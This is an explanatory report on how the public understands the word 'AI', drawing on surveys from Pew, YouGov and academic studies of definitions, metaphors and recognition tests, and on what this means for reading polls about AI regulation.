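# What the public means by "AI" and how that affects support for regulation

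## Why the meaning of "AI" matters to public opinion and law

Artificial intelligence, or AI, is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising faces or predicting who will repay a loan. Governments have begun to write laws about it, and pollsters regularly ask the public whether they should. Suppose a pollster asks two people whether the government should regulate AI, and both say yes. One is thinking of the chatbot her son uses for his homework. The other is thinking of a police camera outside the railway station that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The pollster records the same answer for both, even though a law about false or harmful chatbot answers and a ban on face-matching in public places would each cover only one of these systems.

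The two might still agree, and each might also want limits on the other's example if someone raised it. Or the first person might welcome the camera and want no limits on it. The recorded answers are consistent with both possibilities, and much of the evidence on public support for AI regulation comes from questions of roughly this form.

The *referent* is the particular thing a person has in mind when answering a question about AI, such as a chatbot or a camera. A *lay definition* is what a person without technical training says or assumes AI is. The two can differ, as when someone defines AI as "machines that think" and, a minute later, answers a question about regulation with only the voice assistant in the kitchen in mind.

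### A word without an agreed boundary

Experts cannot tell the public what "AI" means because they have no agreed definition themselves. Schuett's (2019) legal analysis, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, finds no generally accepted definition and notes that people apply the term to systems that play games, write text, predict the structure of proteins and diagnose eye diseases. In a 2016 text, republished with notes as AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), a Stanford University study panel placed intelligence on a spectrum that includes thermostats and cruise control, and on which a pocket calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. On that view, people choose where to draw the line between AI and other software to suit their purpose. The panel thought the lack of a definition had probably helped researchers in their work, but it makes poll answers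 harder to interpret and makes it harder for companies to tell whether a law applies to them.

In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare "AI" to the word "vehicle" in an imagined world that has no other word for cars, bicycles, buses or spacecraft. People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. They think "AI" causes similar confusion because a chatbot and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants share the label but differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

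Several neighbouring words add to the trouble.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Relation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Any step-by-step procedure a computer follows | Putting a phone's contacts in alphabetical order | All AI uses algorithms; many algorithms have nothing to do with AI |
| Machine learning | Methods by which software derives its rules from data instead of having people write them | A spam filter that learns from emails people have marked as junk | The main group of techniques behind current AI |
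| Generative AI | AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code | An app that draws a picture from a typed description | One branch of AI, which relies on machine learning |
| Chatbot | A program that holds a conversation | ChatGPT | The best-known ones are generative AI; simpler ones follow a script |
| Automation | Having a machine do a task people did before | A washing machine | May or may not involve AI |
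| Robot | A machine that carries out actions in the physical world by itself | A robot vacuum cleaner | Often contains AI, but need not |
| Automated decision system | Software that makes, or substantially helps make, decisions about people | Software that scores loan applications | May use machine learning or a fixed formula |

Some of these terms are subsets of others. Generative AI relies on machine learning, which is a type of AI in the glossary of POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, and all of it runs on algorithms. Automation, robots and automated decision systems only partly overlap with AI. The European Union's AI Act covers "AI systems" as it defines them and, under separate rules, general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an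 artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a trained spam filter as an example of an AI system. But a Washington State bill quoted in *What's in a name?*, a survey of definitions by Winters (2022), excludes junk email filters from automated decision systems because they decide nothing about anyone's welfare or rights. A welfare office that ranks applicants with a points table written by hand, by contrast, is using an automated decision system with no machine learning in it. Winters, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, wants the law to cover such tools too, since a simple system can do as much harm as a complex one.

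The station camera belongs to several of these categories at once. Its face-matching software typically relies on machine learning, it automates a task that officers once did from photographs, and it may help decide whom the police stop. The homework chatbot also relies on machine learning but otherwise has little in common with the camera. Treating AI as the same thing as surveillance, robots or automation is *conflation*, because these technologies overlap with AI without being identical to it. Legislatures have not agreed on what counts as AI either. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme that has compiled a handbook of legal definitions of AI, traces nearly all of them to four families.

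### The AI effect

What counts as AI also changes over time. Turning a scanned page into editable text was once a central problem in AI research and is now a menu option on office scanners. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it is commonplace. Schuett quotes John McCarthy, who helped to coin the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, as saying that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". The AI100 panel described a cycle in which people get used to a new technology from AI researchers, stop regarding it as AI, and apply the name to a newer one.

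People disagree about whether it is a bias to stop calling familiar systems "AI". When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics answered that it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves. They may have been changing the standard for intelligence after a machine had met it, or they may have learned that strong chess requires less understanding than people had supposed. Either way, familiar systems drop out of the everyday meaning of the word, so a person who wants "AI" regulated may not be thinking of the software that filters her email or ranks her search results.

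Marketing has the opposite effect. Winters blames hype for expanding what people think of when they hear the term. So people can stop counting old technologies as AI while they start counting new products labeled "AI", some of which may deserve the label less than the spam filter does.

This creates a problem for polls over time as well as between people. *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls* (Mockabee and Bishop, 2011) starts from the principle that a survey question should mean the same thing to everyone who answers it, and adds that its meaning should stay the same from year to year. Its examples are phrases such as "big government" and "the economy", but "AI" looks like a harder case than either. A pollster could have asked about regulating AI in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and could repeat the question word for word in 2026. If support rose, people might have grown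 more worried about the same things, or they might equally be thinking of different things.

Schuett points out that a written legal definition is less exposed to this drift, because the AI effect concerns what people generally call AI and a statute can set its own definition. Legal definitions are not wholly immune, though, since the European Commission treats many years of established use as one possible sign that a system does only "basic data processing" and so falls outside the AI Act's definition.

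### Mistakes and vague words

Some of the differences between the public's answers and an expert's are mistakes, but many are not.

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI. *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* (Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two reasons why respondents may classify something differently from the people who wrote the questionnaire. Respondents may be using a different definition. A census, for example, has a technical rule for where someone "resides", while the person filling in the form thinks of home. Or respondents may share the definition but be unsure about a borderline case, such as a student with a room at college and another at her parents' house. Most categories have borderline cases; a lamp, for example, is less clearly furniture than a chair is.

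A third possibility with AI is that people are wrong about the technology. Someone who believes that OpenAI employees type ChatGPT's replies, or that every factory robot learns from experience, has made a factual mistake however "AI" is defined. But someone who uses "AI" for any machine that replaces a worker may understand how the machine works and simply use the word more broadly than a computer scientist would.

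Even experts disagree about borderline cases. A traditional chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by rules its programmers wrote. The Commission's guidelines list such a program among the systems outside its definition of AI. But they also include "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI, and looking ahead through chess moves is a form of search. Respondents could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the program is AI or ordinary software, since decades of AI research support the first answer and the Commission's example supports the second.

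It is reasonable to call an answer an error only when it rests on a false belief about what a system does, or when no definition in serious use would support it. Other differences are about what the vague word "AI" covers. A pollster has to worry about both, since either can leave two respondents answering different questions. Better information can correct a false belief, but it can't settle what a vague word covers, so the pollster also has to say what she means by "AI".

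### From a word to a rule

Whether any of this affects support for regulation depends on three links, each of which could hold or fail separately.

The first runs from the word "AI" in a pollster's question to whatever the respondent thinks it refers to. In ordinary conversation, the respondent could ask "do you mean ChatGPT, or what?" Conrad and Schober (2000) point out that people normally talk until they believe they understand a word in the same way. A standardised interview largely removes that chance, because interviewers are supposed to read everyone the same words. Respondents can therefore hear the same question and understand "AI" differently.

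The second link is how the example of AI a person has in mind may affect their attitude. People may worry more, less, or the same amount when they think of a police camera rather than a chatbot. Some plausibly have a general feeling about new technology, or about the companies that sell it, and would give the same answer whatever example came to mind.

A little arithmetic shows why the second link matters so much. Suppose that every respondent thinks of either cameras or chatbots. Overall support for regulation is then

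support = (share thinking of cameras × support among them) + (share thinking of chatbots × support among them).

Suppose half the public thinks of cameras when asked about "AI", and 80% of that half wants regulation. The other half thinks of chatbots, and 60% of that half wants regulation. Overall support is then 70%. If a scandal about face recognition raises the share thinking of cameras to 80%, overall support rises to 76%, even if support for regulating each technology stays the same. The 6-point rise equals the 30-point increase in the share thinking of cameras multiplied by the 20-point gap (0.2) in support between the two technologies. If there were no gap, overall support would stay the same however much the public's idea of AI changed, even though people would differ over what they thought the government would be regulating.

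The third link is between a person's attitude to AI and their support for a particular rule. One person who worries about AI may want a ban, another a warning label, and a third may distrust the government too much to want either. "Regulate AI" can also mean different things in law. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of systems meeting the AI Act's definition will face no requirements under it, because the Act imposes duties only for particular uses and risks. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI could want much broader rules than the Act's, or only one narrow part of them.

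What legislators mean by "AI" is a separate question from what the public means. Legislators have lawyers and technical advisers and can borrow definitions from elsewhere, so they could write a precise law even if the public is confused about the term. They could also write a muddled law when the public's ideas are clear. Even if a statute and the public drew the boundary of AI in equally odd places, this would not prove that one had copied the other, since legislators and the public may both have trouble defining a word that has no natural boundary.

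### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers the whole chain, so it matters which part of it a given study can reach.

*Open questions* ask people to say in their own words what AI is or what comes to mind. They give the most direct evidence of what people mean by "AI", but people mention what is vivid or easy to put into words. Someone who says "robots" may well accept, if asked, that a spam filter counts too. *Recognition tests* give people a list of products and ask which of them use AI. These tests show how broadly people apply the term and can expose false beliefs, but the answer key depends on someone's definition of AI. People may also recognise examples of AI in a list that they would not think of unprompted.

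Opinion polls with fixed answers can estimate how many people in a country would choose each answer, if the sample is good, but they don't show what those people had in mind. Mockabee and Bishop recommend asking a random subset of respondents an open follow-up question about this, which is inexpensive. Pollsters can also define the term at the start. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) told their Swiss respondents that AI meant software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. They gave examples from Siri to face recognition, and asked people to set aside the superhuman machines of the *Terminator* films. A definition like this narrows the range of meanings, provided that respondents absorb it and don't return to the everyday sense.

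*Wording experiments* give randomly chosen groups the same question with one term changed, say "AI" in one version and "algorithms" in the other. Because the groups are random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the term. Why the term matters is harder to establish. "AI" may bring a different object to mind, or it may just sound more alarming. If the answers do not differ, people may have understood both terms the same way, or understood them differently but wanted the same thing. Asking the same people again with the terms defined comes closer to testing whether a misunderstanding changes the answer. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a study of interviews about tobacco use, asked respondents what they had taken words like "smoking" to mean, then repeated the questionnaire with standard definitions.

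In *conjoint experiments*, people choose between packages whose features vary at random. A package might be a proposed law that covers either chatbots or police cameras and imposes either a fine or a ban. From many choices, researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's decisions. Because the researchers specify the technology and the policy, the method is useful for studying the links from referent to attitude and from attitude to rule, but it can't show what people think of when nobody specifies a technology.

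Reading a legal text can show what a definition covers, what it leaves out, and often which earlier text its drafters copied. Showing that public confusion shaped the definition would require evidence about the drafting process, such as hearings, earlier versions, and the reasons legislators gave for changing a phrase.

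## What people say when asked what AI is

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to give, "in just a few words", the first type of AI that came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Images and videos came to mind first for 7%, and generative AI or large language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, for 6%.

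Their table lists only answers that at least 3% of people gave. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), have twenty categories. Virtual assistants and social media got 2% each, medical care got 1%, and driverless cars got less than half a percent. There is no category for surveillance, cameras or face recognition. A few such answers may be among the 16% that coders labelled "other" or the 4% they labelled as negative views of AI, but the coders made separate labels for very rare answers, so a large number of surveillance answers seems unlikely. People who hear "AI" are therefore much more likely to think of a chatbot than a police camera.

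Generative AI, defined broadly to include chatbots and images and videos, was the first thing that came to mind for 42% of adults. That is far more than for anything else, but most people named something different, gave an answer that fitted no category, or gave no answer (8%).

A first association is also much less than a definition. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which invites people to name a product, and recorded one answer per person. The text before the question could also affect answers. Until 2025, Pew told people in its surveys that AI learns tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", before asking how much they had heard about it. Pew dropped that sentence in 2026. If Pew had kept it, more people might have named voice assistants or face recognition.

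Familiarity probably explains much of chatbots' lead. In the same survey, 49% of adults said they use them, and 44% had heard a lot about them, up from 28% in August 2024. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* (2022) compared how IT professionals and other people rate examples of AI. People outside IT rated more familiar examples as more typical of AI, but the professionals' ratings showed no such link. If that holds generally, people will first associate AI with whichever AI product they encounter most often, and Pew's 29% may soon change.

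Today's best-known chatbots are AI by any definition in serious use, so people who name a chatbot are not confusing AI with something else, as people who name a robot may be.

### Robots

Robots seem to have been a more common answer before ChatGPT, though the evidence for a decline is weaker than it looks. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. Compared with Pew's 8%, this suggests that the share of people who mention robots has fallen by about two thirds.

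But the two percentages have different bases. Pew's is a share of everyone surveyed, while the British figure leaves out people who had never heard of AI or who declined to describe it. As a share of all 1,078 British respondents, the 156 who mentioned robots make up about 14%. The British survey counted people who mentioned robots anywhere in their description, while Pew counted only those who named them first, though its category also included science fiction. The surveys also took place in different countries. Robots may well have become a less common association since 2019, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

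*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, since it reused the "describe it to a friend" question with 330 Americans. It highlights "computer", "machine", "technology" and "program" as popular nouns in the answers. "Robot" is not on that list, which is consistent with a decline in its use, but the two surveys were done in different countries as well as at different times.

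In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens what first came to mind when they thought of AI, once in their own words and once from a list of ten options. When people used their own words, the largest groups mentioned chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. From the list, 20% chose "robotic automation systems", 13% chose text-generation tools and 10% chose customer support chatbots. The most popular option combines robots with automation, so it isn't clear which of them attracted people. Someone thinking of ChatGPT could reasonably have picked either text-generation tools or customer support chatbots, which together come to 23%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think first of text-generation tools.

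In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. About 8% compared AI to a robot, and the comparison became more common over that period, while chatbots were spreading. *Allied Health Professionals’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* surveyed 231 health workers about what they understood AI to mean. Of the 210 who answered, only 4% defined it as a robot.

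| Study | What people answered | How robots counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | How they would describe AI to a friend | Any mention of robots | 25% of those who answered |
| YouGov | Which of ten options came to mind first | Chose "robotic automation systems" | 20% |
| Cheng and colleagues | The best metaphor for how AI works | Metaphor fell in a "robot" group | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | The first type of AI that came to mind | Named robots or science fiction | 8% |
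| *Allied Health Professionals’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* | What they understood AI to mean | Defined AI as a robot | 4% of answers |

People can mention robots when describing AI without confusing the two. Cave and colleagues summarise their result as 25% of people thinking that AI "meant robots", but they counted mentions of robots, which would include a description such as "the software that lets a robot decide what to do". Some people clearly do equate them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which reports a 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, found that respondents often described AI as computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Nigerian respondent described it only as "Extremely calculative robot".

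Cave and colleagues call it understandable that people conflate AI with robots, since robotics and AI overlap and films usually show AI with a body. They worry that the conflation draws attention to killer robots and away from problems such as biased algorithms. However, there is little direct evidence that films are responsible. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, though every work they named was a film or television series.

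### Descriptions and comparisons

Many people give a fair account of AI when they have room for a sentence instead of a few words. In the British survey, 42% of the descriptions referred to computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions. Cave and colleagues judged these descriptions plausible and had expected fewer of them. Another 12% of respondents mentioned hopes or fears, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy", which expresses a feeling about AI without describing what it is.

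Moreira and colleagues sorted 330 Americans' descriptions of AI into four groups. The largest group, with 132 people, described AI as a system that analyses large amounts of information to find patterns and make predictions. Another 81 described a human-like companion that imitates conversation or emotional support, 76 described a disruptive force that will change jobs and social norms, and 41 described an assistant that saves time. The researchers also combined the most common adjective, noun and verb into a typical definition, "AI is a human-like computer capable of learning". This is close to many textbook definitions, except for the word "human-like".

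The number of groups, four, depends partly on the method. The researchers used a language model to turn each description into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the descriptions into groups. The number of groups has to be set in advance for this algorithm, and the usual way to choose it is to try several numbers and stop where adding another group no longer improves the fit by much. The algorithm also puts each description into exactly one group, so a description saying that AI finds patterns in data and will take people's jobs would have been put in only one of the two groups it fits.

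Cheng and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason, and got 11,790 usable answers. They started from a similar numerical representation of the answers and used an algorithm to group them. The number of groups wasn't set in advance. The algorithm produced fifty and left out about a fifth of the answers. The researchers then discussed the groups and merged them into twenty. For example, they decided that a chef combining ingredients and a person stringing together ideas were both a "synthesizer". Finally, they added the leftover answers that were similar enough to an existing group, which still left about a tenth of all answers unassigned. Other researchers could have merged the groups differently and reported fifteen or thirty kinds of metaphor.

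People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) or an assistant (8%). Over time, they became more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%.

These metaphors are a poor guide to what people believe AI is. Someone who says AI is like a library doesn't believe it is one, and someone who says it is like a robot may be thinking of a chatbot that sounds mechanical. The researchers asked how AI *works*, and told people that the task was about their thinking, not accuracy. The rise in human-like metaphors therefore suggests that more people were thinking of systems that talk, but it doesn't establish that more people believed those systems were human-like in other ways. The growth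 of the robot group is also weak evidence that more people confused AI with robots.

Both research teams also looked at whether people's descriptions of AI were related to their attitudes. Moreira and colleagues found that people who saw AI as merely a prediction tool were less hopeful about it than people who thought it could transform things. In Cheng and colleagues' study, age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and use of AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Which of the twenty metaphors a person had used accounted for another 3 percentage points, and how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor sounded added 6 more, leaving most of the variation unexplained. It is also uncertain whether the descriptions affect attitudes or the reverse, since a person may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. Neither result concerns support for regulation.

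Recent work of this kind comes mostly from the United States and relies on typed answers. In *Making sense of AI*, Jimenez, Kim and Fitzgerald (2026) looked at how lay users negotiate a shifting boundary between human and machine while talking about AI. If the boundary shifts while people talk, a single typed answer records their view at one moment, while they are still forming it.

Some typed answers may come from AI systems rather than people, so an online study of what the public means by AI could partly record how AI systems describe AI. Cheng and colleagues blocked pasting but still removed 276 answers that too closely resembled ChatGPT's. Moreira and colleagues also blocked pasting. The problem has probably grown since. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested what AI agents can do as survey respondents, using a questionnaire that asked for up to five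 associations with "AI".

### Automation at work

People mention *automation* mainly when asked about AI at work. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Texas Tech University, reports two national surveys in the United States. One asked workers about AI in the workplace, and the other asked the general public about AI in everyday life. The researchers used software to analyse the open answers. Workers stressed efficiency and automation, while the general public connected AI with a variety of everyday technologies.

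The simpler explanation for this difference is that each person has several ideas of AI and the question brings one of them to mind. Workers could instead have a different idea of AI from other people, but most workers also belong to the general public, and the two surveys differed in setting as well as group. Pew's results fit the simpler explanation, since its question mentioned no setting and only 1% of respondents gave an answer about work, employment or jobs.

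*Welcome to the Brave New World* also found that social background and personality were related to how positive or negative people's definitions of AI were, and that people who trusted AI more defined it more positively. These links concern only tone, so they don't help pollsters with the more useful question of who thinks of a factory robot and who thinks of a chatbot.

Open answers seldom give enough detail to show whether people conflate AI with automation. Someone who says that AI speeds up work by taking over tasks is right about a good deal of AI. They conflate the two only if they would apply the word "AI" to any machine that takes over a task, including a washing machine or a payroll program that follows fixed rules. One British respondent told Cave and colleagues that AI was "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it". Taken literally, this covers all computerised automation,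 but the respondent may just have been brief. South Korean respondents to Kelley and colleagues often brought up home automation, such as checking the gas and the contents of the fridge from a phone, but only some of those systems contain AI.

People associate AI much more strongly with lost jobs. When Moreira and colleagues asked the same 330 people about their fears and hopes for AI, reduced employment was the most common theme. People evidently expect AI to automate work, whether or not they think all automation is AI.

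### Surveillance

Surveillance follows a similar pattern, but people describe AI in terms of it even less often. Pew's full results have no category for it. None of the four groups of definitions or the twenty kinds of metaphor is about watching people, although a few metaphors come close, such as an all-knowing god who is always present.

Surveillance comes up when researchers ask about feelings or fears. Kelley and colleagues asked people in eight countries what emotions they felt on hearing the phrase "artificial intelligence". The coders needed separate labels for surveillance, tracking, privacy and devices that are "always listening". One American wrote that seeing advertisements after a conversation made them suspect their phone was eavesdropping. The researchers then combined these labels with others, such as job loss and fear, into a group called "Worrying", which covered 23% of respondents,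 so the main results don't show how many of them had surveillance in mind.

Moreira and colleagues also recorded fears of unauthorised surveillance, which they grouped with crime and exploitation by companies and governments under a theme about irresponsible use. YouGov, which interviewed Americans about AI at greater length, made "privacy, data and surveillance" a separate theme. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of people said that wider use of AI would make their personal information less secure, though hardly any of them can have named surveillance as their first thought.

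Open answers suggest that people see surveillance as a possible use or consequence of AI rather than equating the two. They mention it when asked what could go wrong. A questionnaire that opens with risks may therefore lead some people to think of police cameras when they would otherwise have thought of ChatGPT.

### What people pictured while answering a poll

All of these studies asked about AI directly, which leaves open what people have in mind when they answer an ordinary poll question. Interviews can get closer. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) began its interviews with open questions, before presenting AI in any particular way. But the most direct approach is the open follow-up question that Mockabee and Bishop recommend.

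In October 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the pollster Second Raven asked 500 US adults a question from the polling company Ipsos about whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had been thinking mainly of generative AI tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured something futuristic that they had never used. This agrees well with Pew's finding that chatbots are the most common association, followed by many less common ones, and it suggests that first associations carry over into answers about AI in general.

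Second Raven found that opinions of AI differed more by which effects people had considered than by which product they had pictured. About 36% had thought about effects on society, such as lost jobs, privacy or the power of large companies. Of this group, 31% said the benefits were greater than the harms and 39% said the opposite. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, the figures were 62% and 10%. Two people who both pictured ChatGPT could therefore have given opposite answers because one was thinking about her own emails and the other about his colleagues' jobs.

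This is a single survey by a firm with an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss something, and the interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered. Someone who dislikes AI may cite jobs and privacy when asked to explain why, even if they weren't thinking about either when they answered. To test whether these thoughts affect people's answers, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to think about different topics before answering.

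## Which technologies people recognise as AI

Recognition tests show people a list of technologies and ask which ones use AI. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still say that a spam filter or a doorbell camera does. Researchers can also vary the term in the question to find out whether people treat "AI", "robotics" and "automation" as the same thing.

### Four terms and ten products

For a survey experiment by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Each respondent saw one of four terms, chosen at random ("artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics"), and ticked which of ten listed technologies they thought used it. About 500 people saw each term. The researchers left the terms undefined to learn how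 people already understood them.

| Product | Ticked for "AI" | Ticked for "automation" | Ticked for "robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots that interact with people | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 60% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% | 36% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% | 65% | 58% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 68% |
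| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 23% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 20% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 18% |

Zhang and Dafoe count all ten products as using AI or machine learning. Most people who saw the term "AI" recognised the assistants, speakers, social robots, driverless cars and drones, but fewer than four in ten recognised each of the four online services at the bottom of the table. On average, people who saw "automation" ticked about one more product than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" ticked about half a product fewer.

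The Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that ran the survey, published an F-test for each product. The test compares how much the four groups' answers differ with how much they would differ by chance, and its result is usually close to 1 if the term has no effect. The result was 1.05 for social robots and between 9 and 56 for the other nine products.

When there is nothing to find, a single test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in twenty, but ten independent tests give at least one about 40% of the time. The researchers ran ten tests, so they divided the threshold by ten, to 0.5% (a Bonferroni correction). All nine products easily met this stricter threshold.

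The choice of term made a difference to the answers for nine of the ten products, though not always between all four terms. For photo tagging, for example, "AI" and "machine learning" got almost identical results (36% and 35%), and the difference came from the other two terms.

### Why people ticked so few

On average, people who saw the term "AI" ticked fewer than five of the ten products. Zhang and Dafoe suggest this may be because people weren't paying attention, knew little about AI, or no longer thought of familiar products as AI.

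Inattention clearly affected the answers. Only 68% of the people who saw "robotics" ticked industrial robots, even though both terms contain the word "robot". The study used the time people spent on the survey as a rough measure of attention. Its estimates imply that someone who finished in eight minutes ticked about 1.4 fewer products than someone who took the median time of 13 minutes. Taking longer than 13 minutes made little difference. People who hurried may also have known less about technology, so inattention may not explain the whole gap.

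Inattention can't explain why people ticked some products much more often than others. Each respondent saw the list in random order, so careless people should have missed Siri about as often as film recommendations. Random assignment should also have put similar numbers of careless people in each group, which would make the differences between terms look smaller than they are. If 68% is close to the highest share any product could get in this survey, then 63% for virtual assistants suggests that nearly everyone who was paying attention recognised them as AI.

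Low awareness better explains why many people don't recognise the online services as AI. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. A person can use Google Translate every day without learning anything about how it works.

The AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar, fits only part of the pattern. Siri and smart speakers were also familiar in 2018, yet most people ticked them. Many users of Google Search had probably never thought of it as AI, but a single survey can't distinguish them from people who once did and later stopped. The products that most people ticked either talk or move around by themselves, while the four online services run in the background.

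Zhang and Dafoe's list also had no wrong answers, so a respondent who ticked everything would have got full marks. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,006 people in eight countries in June 2021 and included products that may not count as AI. About half of respondents picked search engines and recommendations as AI, but 33% picked calculators and 26% picked text editors. Some people therefore apply "AI" more broadly than experts do, and others more narrowly.

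Scantamburlo and colleagues began by defining AI as computer systems that do tasks which usually require intelligence, such as reasoning or making decisions. Someone who took this definition literally could reasonably have picked the calculator, because long division requires intelligence when a person does it.

### Six everyday uses

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center test of 11,004 US adults in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Each of the six questions named a setting, such as email, and asked which of four things uses AI. People could also answer "not sure".

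| Setting | Correct answer | Chose it | Chose another | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Customer service | A chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65% | 14% | 20% |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 15% | 20% |
| Devices in the home | A security camera that gives an alert about an unrecognised person at the door | 62% | 16% | 21% |
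| Music | A playlist recommendation | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Email | Sorting messages as spam | 51% | 22% | 27% |

Three in ten people answered all six questions correctly, and about as many got two or fewer right. On five of the six questions, people who didn't choose the correct answer were more likely to be unsure than to choose a wrong one.

Hardly anyone names a camera when asked what AI brings to mind, but most people recognise a front-door security camera as AI when they see it on a list. First associations therefore leave out some of the technologies people recognise as AI. People might feel differently about a police camera that watches the street.

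Some of the wrong answers were examples of automation without AI, and they give some idea of how often people confuse the two. In the question about devices in the home, 8% chose a thermostat programmed to change the temperature at certain times and 5% chose a timer for the lights. In the email question, 13% chose scheduling a message to send later, the most common wrong answer in the test. The confusion is probably more common than these figures suggest, because people could choose only one answer. Someone who thought that both the camera and the thermostat used AI would probably have chosen the camera and got the question right.

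Question format also affects comparisons over time. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 28% of the people who saw the term "AI" ticked Netflix or Amazon recommendations, while 64% of Pew's respondents chose product recommendations in 2022. The surveys differed too much to show that awareness had more than doubled. Zhang and Dafoe asked which products, "if any", use AI, but Pew's question implied that one of the four options did, so people only had to pick the most likely one. Pew had also given respondents a one-sentence description of AI earlier in the survey, while Zhang and Dafoe gave no definition.

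Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got every question right, compared with 14% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well. People who did well were also less worried about AI. Of those with full marks, 31% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 42% of those who got two or fewer right. Recognising AI may make people less worried, but education or income could equally explain both the higher scores and the lower concern.

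Pew doesn't appear to have repeated the test, and more recent surveys have mostly used easier or vaguer questions. When the Office for National Statistics asked adults in Great Britain in 2023 how often they could recognise that they were using AI, 17% said often or always and 33% said hardly ever or never. The office warns that people may be better or worse at this than they believe. An expert-group document from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, recommends asking only about conscious use of AI and about specific activities. This avoids asking people to report on AI they haven't noticed, but it would also leave out most people's use of spam filters.

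### Doubtful answer keys

Some of the answers marked wrong in these tests are defensible. Many industrial robots use no AI and simply repeat a fixed sequence of movements that an engineer programmed. The 60% of people who didn't tick industrial robots for "AI" may have been thinking of those.

In 2022 many customer service chatbots followed scripts or matched keywords, so whether Pew's "correct" answer was correct depended on the chatbot. The Office for National Statistics noted that it couldn't tell whether the chatbots people complained about in its 2023 survey used AI. Pew counted a thermostat that follows a schedule as a wrong answer, but Pew Research Center (2026) has since asked Americans whether they own a thermostat "with AI features". Someone who owns one could easily have chosen the thermostat in the earlier test.

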